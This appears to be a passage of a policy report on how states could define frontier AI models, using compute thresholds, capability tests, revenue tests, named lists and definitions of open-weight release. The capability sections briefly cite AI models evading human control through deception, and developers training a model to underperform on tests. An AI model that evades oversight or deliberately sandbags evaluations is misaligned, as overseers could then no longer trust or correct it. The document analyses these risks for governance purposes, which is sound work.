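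The Commission also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. A model of that size would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula above, but very few people would call it a frontier model.

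Chinese law sets no comparable compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite a draft AI law, published by Chinese scholars in 2024, that referred to models reaching "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use. A treaty between China and the United States would have to set a figure or leave that decision to a later body.

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor it from 10^22, and prohibit using more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats all three figures. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, the draft treats unauthorised training that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The EU's presumption, by contrast, allows a developer to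 present evidence about its model.

The two models from 2024 fall on different sides of these lines:

| Line in FLOP | Where it applies | Effect above the line | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | Above | Above |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Sign of a general-purpose model | Above | Above |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Ban on training | Above | Above |
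| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | Above | Below |
| 10^26 | Revoked US order; California, New York and Illinois | Reporting or safety duties | Below | Below |

MIRI's ban applies to training, not possession, so nobody would have to delete either model. MIRI deliberately set the threshold far below the frontier, arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. It estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would reach many more developers than any existing law does. MIRI set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

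Some limits apply to clusters of chips rather than to training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes the two because a cluster can run models as well as train them. The Biden order asked for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The MIRI draft would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations at their full 16-bit speed, or five years at 40 per cent of that speed.

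### What counts towards the total

Two governments could agree on a limit of 10^24 operations and still disagree about whether a given model exceeds it, because the total depends on several counting rules.

Whether a model exceeds a compute limit can depend on the number format used to train it. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and most developers now train with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, another draft, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which, read literally, would exclude most modern training. Officials could instead convert shorter operations into 32-bit ones, but the total would then depend on the conversion rate. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for V3 in 8-bit numbers. If four of those operations counted as one, the model's total would fall from 3.3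 × 10^24 to about 8 × 10^23, below the threshold for MIRI's ban. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The Biden order also counted operations on whole numbers, whereas the EU Act's definition mentions only floating-point ones.

California adds any later training to the compute used in a model's original training run, and the EU count is also cumulative. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training, which also covers any training of models that existed before the agreement. Under this limit, anyone could keep using Llama 3.1 405B but could add only about 0.25% to the compute Meta used to train it. The draft's definitions don't make clear whether successive runs on the same model would be added together.

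Many developers train models on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. The EU count includes the compute used to generate this text, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The MIRI draft excludes it, because it counts only processes that optimise a model's parameters. The difference can be large. Suppose a developer has a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B write five trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. That takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the new ones, the training takes only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

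*Derivative models.* A company that modifies someone else's model may use very little compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on the duties of a model's provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over a hundred times what the MIRI draft would allow. The Commission's allowance grows with the original model's compute. Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest training run in Epoch's published summary. If its weights were available, another company could add more than 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training without exceeding the one-third threshold, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed every threshold in the table.

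For compressed or distilled versions, the Commission also counts the compute used to train the original model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes this rule as a way to decide whether the smaller version is a general-purpose model. Without it, a company could compress a model far above the 10^23 FLOP threshold with little extra compute and present the result as below the threshold.

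Definitions may differ on whether a compute limit covers failed runs and the many trial runs developers make to choose settings. According to PPC Land, the EU counts computation that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. On that description, an abandoned run would probably not count if none of its weights went into the finished model. Under the MIRI draft, large searches for the best settings are training runs if they update parameters. Its ban would also apply to a run that crossed 10^24 and then failed, because the offence is the training, not the finished model. That is a sensible rule for a ban, because a developer could otherwise call any discovered run a failed experiment.

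### How many models cross each line

Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 published models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. It counted each large training run once, so the many modified versions of Llama 3.1 405B do not appear separately. The count also predates the leading models of 2026.

Most of these figures are estimates, because developers often keep the necessary details secret. Epoch could calculate some totals from the number of parameters and tokens. For others it inferred compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known totals. It put Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on the method would have wrongly placed that model above the EU threshold. Officials need the developer's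 records to apply the threshold with any confidence, and a foreign government has no automatic right to see them.

The number of covered models should rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set exactly at the frontier is a tenth of the frontier after about 17 months. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected the number of notable models above 10^26:

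| By the start of | Projected models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | About 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | More than 200 |

The last figure is very uncertain, ranging from 61 models, if investment levels off and few companies keep up, to 528, if investment booms. Epoch counts a model and its later versions as one entry, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, count once. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Many more models are already above 10^23, at least 324 by Epoch's count in May 2025.

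An agreement could avoid this growth by comparing models with each other. Epoch AI's database *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The threshold rises as training compute grows, and a model keeps its status after others overtake it. This is a clearer version of what the Bletchley Declaration attempted with the word "today's". This rule works well for a database, because its editors can classify models after release, but a developer would find it harder to obey, because whether its planned model ranks tenth or eleventh depends on what its rivals release first.

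### The same ability for less compute

MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and suspects that the recent pace is much faster. Epoch puts the yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3. At a factor of three, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months. This would take nearly four years at the slow end of Epoch's range and about 17 months at the fast end.

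Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart. DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Meta's on most of the tests it ran, with less than a tenth of the training compute. A developer's own tests deserve some caution, but even rough equality would be a problem for a law that covers only Meta's model.

A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover too many models as developers use more compute, and it misses small models with abilities that once required a large one. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second. States that want to watch only the few most advanced developers should raise it as the frontier advances. States concerned about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, should lower it as models need less compute to gain that ability.

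MIRI's draft would restrict research into better training methods in order to slow the erosion of compute thresholds. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI still calls the thresholds a gamble, partly because some research might continue in secret. Existing laws don't restrict this research, so their thresholds become less effective as fast as the industry improves its methods.

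Distillation further widens the gap between compute and ability. Suppose a developer collects ten billion tokens of answers from a leading model that uses 400 billion parameters per token. Producing them takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold, while training the leading model may have taken 10^26 FLOP or more. Counting that full amount toward every distilled model would make a tiny model trained on a few of those answers look like a frontier model, and a company distilling a rival's closed model would not know what figure to add.

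Developers can also use more compute after training, by having a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed existing threshold rules and found that none attached duties to this later use. It suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but the loophole is real, because compute used for answering doesn't count toward the training total.

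Running a model on any single problem takes little compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion operations for each token it produces, so a thousand attempts at one question, each 10,000 tokens long, would take roughly 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the model's training compute. Adding all such use to the training total would not fix the definition, because a model would then cross the threshold by becoming popular, and the developer of an open-weight model could not know the total.

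This kind of use is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out longer tasks with the help of other software, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

Besides heavy use of compute after training, Ansari lists three broad ways to stay below a threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: training an existing smaller model further, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a model that someone has already trained. How well a definition withstands these methods depends mostly on how it counts compute. Counting only the developer's latest training run would miss all three, while a cumulative count would catch more of them, provided the developer knew and disclosed the history of every part it used. Developers may use these methods without meaning to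 evade a threshold, since each is also a normal way to save money.

### Compute as a first filter

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) concedes that training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, and a less direct one than a model's capabilities. It still supports using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, because compute is relatively easy to measure. Tests of those models' capabilities would then help decide which safety measures to require. Pistillo and colleagues take the same position, and add that any compute threshold needs a procedure for updating it.

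This is a good defence of the EU's arrangement. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute has to notify the Commission and assess the model, but it can contest the presumption. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. A rough measure can be worth having because, without one, officials would have to test hundreds of models or rely on developers to volunteer that their models were dangerous.

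Further tests can clear a model flagged unnecessarily for exceeding the compute limit, but nobody will run those tests on a model trained below it. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below the limit, and officials may learn about them only after release. By then, officials could still restrict a closed model but not an open-weight one.

MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP regardless of what the model could do, with exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. MIRI accepts that this would block many harmless models because it thinks that missing one dangerous model could kill everyone. A government that doesn't share that fear has little reason to accept the same limit, though it might accept 10^24 as a trigger for reporting. Negotiators would therefore do better to settle what happens above a threshold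 before they argue about its value.

The AI Act has a partial remedy for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its developer trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it has to justify the decision on grounds other than compute.

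## Can capability tests, company size or named lists pick them out better?

States could define frontier models by what the models can do, by the size of the companies that build them, or by listing them by name, instead of by compute. Governments and companies have tried all three approaches without settling on any. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, November 2026) still found no agreed definition of frontier AI.

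Four questions help compare the alternatives. Can a developer tell before training whether its model will count as a frontier model? Can a rival state check whether it does? Will the definition still pick out the right models in a few years? How easily can a developer or a government get around it? *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) discusses versions of all four in its advice to California. Training compute does well on the first question because the developer plans it in advance, but it does badly on the third.

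### Dangerous abilities

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used its compute threshold only as a stopgap, until the Commerce Department could write more detailed technical conditions. The order's main definition was about ability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces it in full. A "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

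- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A developer could not avoid this definition by adding safeguards. A model that refused to discuss nerve agents still counted if someone could easily train the refusal away. That is the right rule for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do that training. But the definition's minimum size excluded a model with eight billion parameters, however dangerous it was, and small models keep improving.

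Developers can try to forecast a model's abilities from smaller training runs, but Ravindran and colleagues cite several analyses that cast doubt on such forecasts, because some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Other researchers think these jumps partly result from how the tests are scored. A capability definition is therefore poorly suited to restricting training, but it can still restrict release, since a developer can test a finished model before publishing its weights.

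A rival state would find it harder to check a model's capabilities. To find out whether a model makes a weapon substantially easier to build, researchers might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets. A foreign government can't do this properly with a closed model, because it can only reach the model through a service that refuses the relevant questions. It can test an open-weight model this way, but only after the weights are public, when the result comes too late to affect the release.

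Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they knew of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release. They point to legal obstacles on both sides: China restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and American export controls and investment reviews can block access to AI technology.

A capability definition goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^24. But developers can easily game test results. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that the tester gives it, so a developer that wants a low score can get one by testing carelessly. It could also train the model to do badly on the test.

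Despite these problems, developers mostly use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's original 2024 review relied on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains the choice as a compromise, because capabilities are closer to the danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have decades of failure data, which AI companies lack.

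Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union tried to move towards shared thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They planned to define such capabilities and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no agreed thresholds. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

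### Comparison with the best models

Any fixed level of performance eventually becomes ordinary. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon reached the limit. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

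A definition that compares models with the most advanced ones doesn't need updating as models improve. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, accepted such a definition in Seoul, a day before the ministers' statement. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which limits frontier AI to versatile, highly capable models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this covers almost no developers, because even the second-best model doesn't match the best one, and its developer would have no duties. The signatories presumably meant something looser, but they didn't say how close to the best a model has to come.

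The Frontier Model Forum's members must be developing advanced models, so it needed a rule for who qualifies. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

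Suppose three models take the same test, on which no earlier model scored above 50. In January 2026, an American company widely deploys model A, which scores 60. In June, a Chinese company releases model B, which scores 62. In September, another American company deploys model C, which scores 75. In December 2026, all three are frontier models under the Forum's rule, but only C satisfies a literal reading of the Seoul definition. Under the Forum's rule, A drops out of the category in June 2027, when the higher-scoring B has been out for a year. B drops out in September 2027, when C has been out for a year, even though neither A nor B has changed.

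Brundage and colleagues use a similar definition, which covers any general-purpose model or system that trails the best by a year or less across many benchmarks. Including systems lets them count the software around a model, such as tools that let it search, write code or coordinate several copies of itself. They don't require the leading model to be widely deployed. If C's developer had kept C for internal use, the Forum would not have counted it against B, but under this definition B's one-year period might still have started with C.

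They acknowledge that the definition has weaknesses. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to this year's and few systems would fall between them, whereas many would if progress sped up. The definition also misses a specialised model that does poorly on general tests but is very good at, say, designing toxins. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a model meeting any one of them would be covered.

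A relative line is the hardest for a developer to predict, because the developer has to guess both its own results and its rivals'. A foreign government can check it more easily than a test for weapons skills, at least for models on sale, since many general benchmarks are public and anyone with access to the model can run them. But developers can also train on public questions to raise a score, or avoid training on them to keep it down.

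In an agreement between states, a relative line means that one country's progress can end another's duties. When an American company deploys a much better model, Chinese models that trail it lose their frontier status a year later, and China's duties for those models end. China would benefit without doing anything, and the United States could not benefit in the same way while its companies led. A state whose companies are more than a year behind could even support a strict ban, because the ban would apply only to others. Negotiators could avoid this by covering the best few models in each country, regardless of which country leads.

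The moving line also turns a ban on publishing frontier models into a delay. Once C has been widely deployed for a year, anyone could publish the weights of a model almost as good. A year may be long enough to repair software that such a model could attack. The delay does much less to reduce the risk from biological weapons, because a model's ability to help make one would be just as dangerous a year later.

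### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

Lawmakers can combine measures, but which models a law covers then depends on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. The Institute for Law & AI compares two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, *or* if it used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that amount in 2024. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it several times. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a new model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million.

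Three invented models show the difference:

| Training compute | Cost | Performance against a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations | May version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Better | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Better | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | Equal | Covered | Not covered |

When the legislature made the change, the cost condition excluded no models, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But the price of computation has fallen for decades, and each further fall would have exempted more models. A state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure. The May version had the opposite problem, because it would have covered more models as training methods improved.

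If a treaty included a cost condition, states would also have to agree on whose prices to use. SB 1047 used the average market price of rented computing, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Prices differ between countries, and a government that subsidised its data centres could bring a training run below the limit even though the run used just as many chips.

Unlike most capability tests, the performance test in the May version could be applied before training, because it depended on what a developer could reasonably expect. But no company had released a model trained with 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody could test. SALT II had a firmer standard because it compared missiles with ones that the two sides had already deployed. An AI agreement could similarly name an existing model and publish its test scores.

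### The size of the company

California's current law, SB 53, applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, describes how lawmakers in other states settled on the same wording. Illinois matched it. New York first set a $100 million minimum for compute costs and covered distilled models, but in March 2026 it replaced both provisions with California's language.

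Federal legislators took up the same figure of $500 million in annual revenue. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The draft put binding duties on "large frontier developers" with revenue above that figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also set a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers". In July the sponsors introduced part of the package as the FRONTIER Act, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen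 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, so it can tell early whether a revenue test covers it. The test's main purpose is to spare small firms the paperwork. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. A large company could try to avoid the test by moving its research into a subsidiary without customers, although California prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue.

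Brundage and colleagues make a broader case for looking at companies. They argue that a model's risks depend on how the company secures its computers, who can overrule a safety team and what staff do with the model internally. A model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, and auditors who test only the products on sale will miss all of this. Arnold and Bernardo prefer thresholds on compute to thresholds on developers, because the risks come from the models and developers vary a great deal. Each argument holds for a different kind of duty. It makes sense to require a company to protect its weights from theft whatever it trains next, but a limit on release has to identify a model, because a large company may publish dozens of small, harmless models alongside its best.

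Revenue is a poor test for an agreement between states. A government laboratory has none, so a state could escape the treaty by moving its most advanced training there. Private companies often keep their accounts confidential, so a foreign government would struggle to check them. The test would also treat open-weight developers unevenly. A developer that gives away its models and sells little else would stay below the $500 million line, while Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, is far above it because of its online shops. A treaty could use spending on AI instead, which could cover government laboratories, but states are hardly more open about their research budgets.

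### Naming the models

The European Commission can designate a model under the AI Act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider. Five are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests. The other two are the model's reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once it has 10,000 registered business users, and the number of registered end-users.

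The criteria have no fixed weighting, so the Commission can respond to a small model that turns out to be unusually capable. The last two criteria work badly for open-weight models. A hosted service has registered users, but people can download a model's weights without registering with the developer and pass on copies without any record.

If the line is a judgement, developers would find it hard to build a model just below it, but also hard to know whether their model falls above it. Most of the evidence for a designation appears only after training, and some, such as the number of users, only after release, which is usually too late for an open-weight model. A rival government can easily see which models are on the list, but can't easily tell whether another model belongs there.

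A list made by two states would also need a rule about who adds names. If each government designated its own country's models, it could leave out any it wanted to protect. If both had to agree, either could block a name. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took until 2019 to add the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 to the treaty's schedules, and a leading AI model may be outdated in less time than that.

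The Toxic Substances Control Act, an American law, suggests a way to reduce the harm from delay. It restricts the manufacture of any "new" chemical, and the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of those that are not new. The Institute for Law & AI discusses a similar test for AI, under which models would leave the frontier category once regulators understood them well enough. Any model not on the list of cleared models would be covered from its first day, and a developer could not escape by changing its name. The test would need a minimum level of compute or ability, because otherwise every student project would count as a frontier model until an official cleared it. Governments would also argue over which models to clear instead of which to list, and each would still want to favour its own.

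### Whose tests?

Maldonado wants Congress to leave the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on the abilities that these laws are meant to address, and update it as the technology advanced. A technical agency could respond to a new training method faster than a legislature, and it could examine a dangerous ability directly.

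The proposal suits American law better than an agreement with China. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and tasked it with evaluating AI systems. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft also planned coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded governments" and expressly excluded China. Beijing would be unlikely to accept limits on Chinese companies that depended on CAISI's tests, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese agency's tests.

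Two competent agencies could also reach opposite results with the same questions. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2 per cent of independent attempts. An agency that allows one attempt finds a 2 per cent success rate. An agency that allows a hundred attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, finds a rate of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, only the second agency's country would class the model as a frontier model. The second method is closer to how a determined attacker would behave, but it costs a hundred times as much to run.

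The agencies would have good reasons not to share everything. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about how to build one, and developers who obtained the questions could train their models to pass or fail. The agencies could begin with open-weight models that both countries already have. Each could test the same file with its own methods and share only the scores, and neither would need access to the other's closed models. If the scores differed widely, the governments would know that a shared capability threshold would not yet mean the same thing to both.

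## What counts as releasing a model's weights?

A treaty restricting the release of open-weight models would have to define what counts as release, and existing legal texts differ on this even in ordinary cases.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is open-weight in the ordinary sense. It would probably count as "published" under American export law, but it very likely fails the European Union's test for open-source models. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but the licence requires some large companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use it commercially. Moonshot opened K3 to customers as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, in a 1.56-terabyte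 download.

### What changes hands

A developer can publish a model's weights, its architecture (the design that determines how the model combines its numbers), the code for running it, the code for training it and the training data. To run the model, a user needs the weights, the architecture and some code. To rebuild it or check what it learned from, the user also needs the training code and data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, lists other things developers commonly withhold, including documentation and the procedures for filtering the data.

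Withholding a model's code or training data matters a great deal to scientists, but much less to a government worried about misuse. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs the weights but not the original training data. A treaty that defined release as publishing weights, code and data together would not cover most open-weight models.

A definition should also cover indirect ways of releasing weights. In 2023 the developers of Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model, published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. The differences were useless alone, but anyone who had LLaMA's weights could add the differences to them and get Vicuna's full weights.

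The drafters then have to decide who must be able to get the file, on what licence terms, and whether it matters that the developer could still retrieve it. Licence terms are the weakest safeguard of the three. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### The EU's test of licence and payment

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) interpret the conditions for this exemption. The licence must allow everyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. It does not have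 to release the training data, but it must publish a summary of the data's content.

The European Commission interprets these freedoms strictly. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Providers may verify their users' identities for safety reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for instance by country of origin. They may also require credit and prohibit particular uses that would put public safety at significant risk.

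Charging for a model also disqualifies it, and the Commission defines charging broadly. A provider is charging if academics use the model free but companies pay, or if it offers the model only on its own website alongside paid advertisements. Requiring personal data also counts, unless the provider uses the data solely for security. Providers may still sell optional support.

K3's licence, on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, starts generously. Anyone may use, modify and distribute the model, or even sell copies. Two clauses then apply to larger businesses:

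- A company that sells access to language models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose, if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any twelve consecutive months.
- A commercial product must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

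Neither clause applies to a company's internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners. A start-up that earned $5 million a year from renting out K3 wouldn't need an agreement with Moonshot, unless a parent company took the group's revenue above $20 million. A bank with $10 billion in revenue could build K3 into its customer app without an agreement, because the licence doesn't treat a model embedded in a product's features as a service. But if the bank also had a cloud business that sold access to another model, it would need Moonshot's agreement even for the app.

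The agreement clause very likely fails the EU test because it requires some companies to get further permission, depending on their business and size. The display clause on its own might pass as a form of credit. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, had only a display clause, so the AI Act might treat K2 as open source and K3 as something else, although the public can download both just as easily. The difference may not matter to Moonshot, because a model as capable as K3 may pose a systemic risk under the Act and would then get no exemption, whatever its licence.

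### "Published" technology in American export law

US export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, do not apply to technology or software that is already published. The bureau's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as technology "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include public libraries and subscriptions that any individual can buy. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from an American national laboratory, also lists posting on a public website. Since paid access can count as publication, a developer that sold its weights to anyone for $1,000 and let buyers pass on copies would have published them under American law but would fail the EU test.

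The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) applied this definition to AI models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but did not cover published weights. Foreign customers could still use the closed models through a service. The bureau concentrated on weights because rivals can often find or reconstruct an architecture, whereas training new weights for such a model takes thousands of advanced chips. Companies were due to start complying with most of the framework on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind it. The definition of "published" is still in force.

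The framework also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. Officials would estimate how much training compute it took to match the best open-weight model, and control only the closed models trained with at least that much. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26 operations, an American company could export weights trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence, but would need one for weights trained with 5 × 10^26. A Chinese developer could have raised this threshold by publishing the weights of a better model, which would have lifted the controls on some American models.

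People could modify a published model and keep the result private without making it subject to controls, provided their further training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example above, that compute is 3 × 10^26 operations, so the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25.

### "Widely available" weights

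President Biden's 2023 executive order called for a report on powerful models whose weights are "widely available". It gave public posting on the internet as an example but did not define the phrase. The report was assigned to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In its request for comments, NTIA (2024) asked whether weights should count as widely available once they reach a certain number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million, or whether the test should be open publication instead.

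NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended monitoring such models but not yet restricting them. The web version treats 10 billion parameters as the executive order's minimum size, so the report covers only some of what people call open-weight AI.

Whether weights are "widely available" depends on who can get the file, regardless of the developer's licence. K3 qualifies because anyone can download it. The term is harder to apply when a developer gives the weights to a limited group. If a treaty set the threshold at 10,000 recipients, a developer could stop at 9,999, much as navies built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons under a treaty limit. Any of those recipients could then post the file publicly.

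### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, adopted a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't have to publish data it has no right to share.

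K3 fails because some companies have to ask Moonshot's permission. Even K2's display clause raised doubts. Maffulli's *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025) raised it on the OSI's mailing list soon after the release. "Badgeware" is an old term for software whose licence requires users to show the maker's name.

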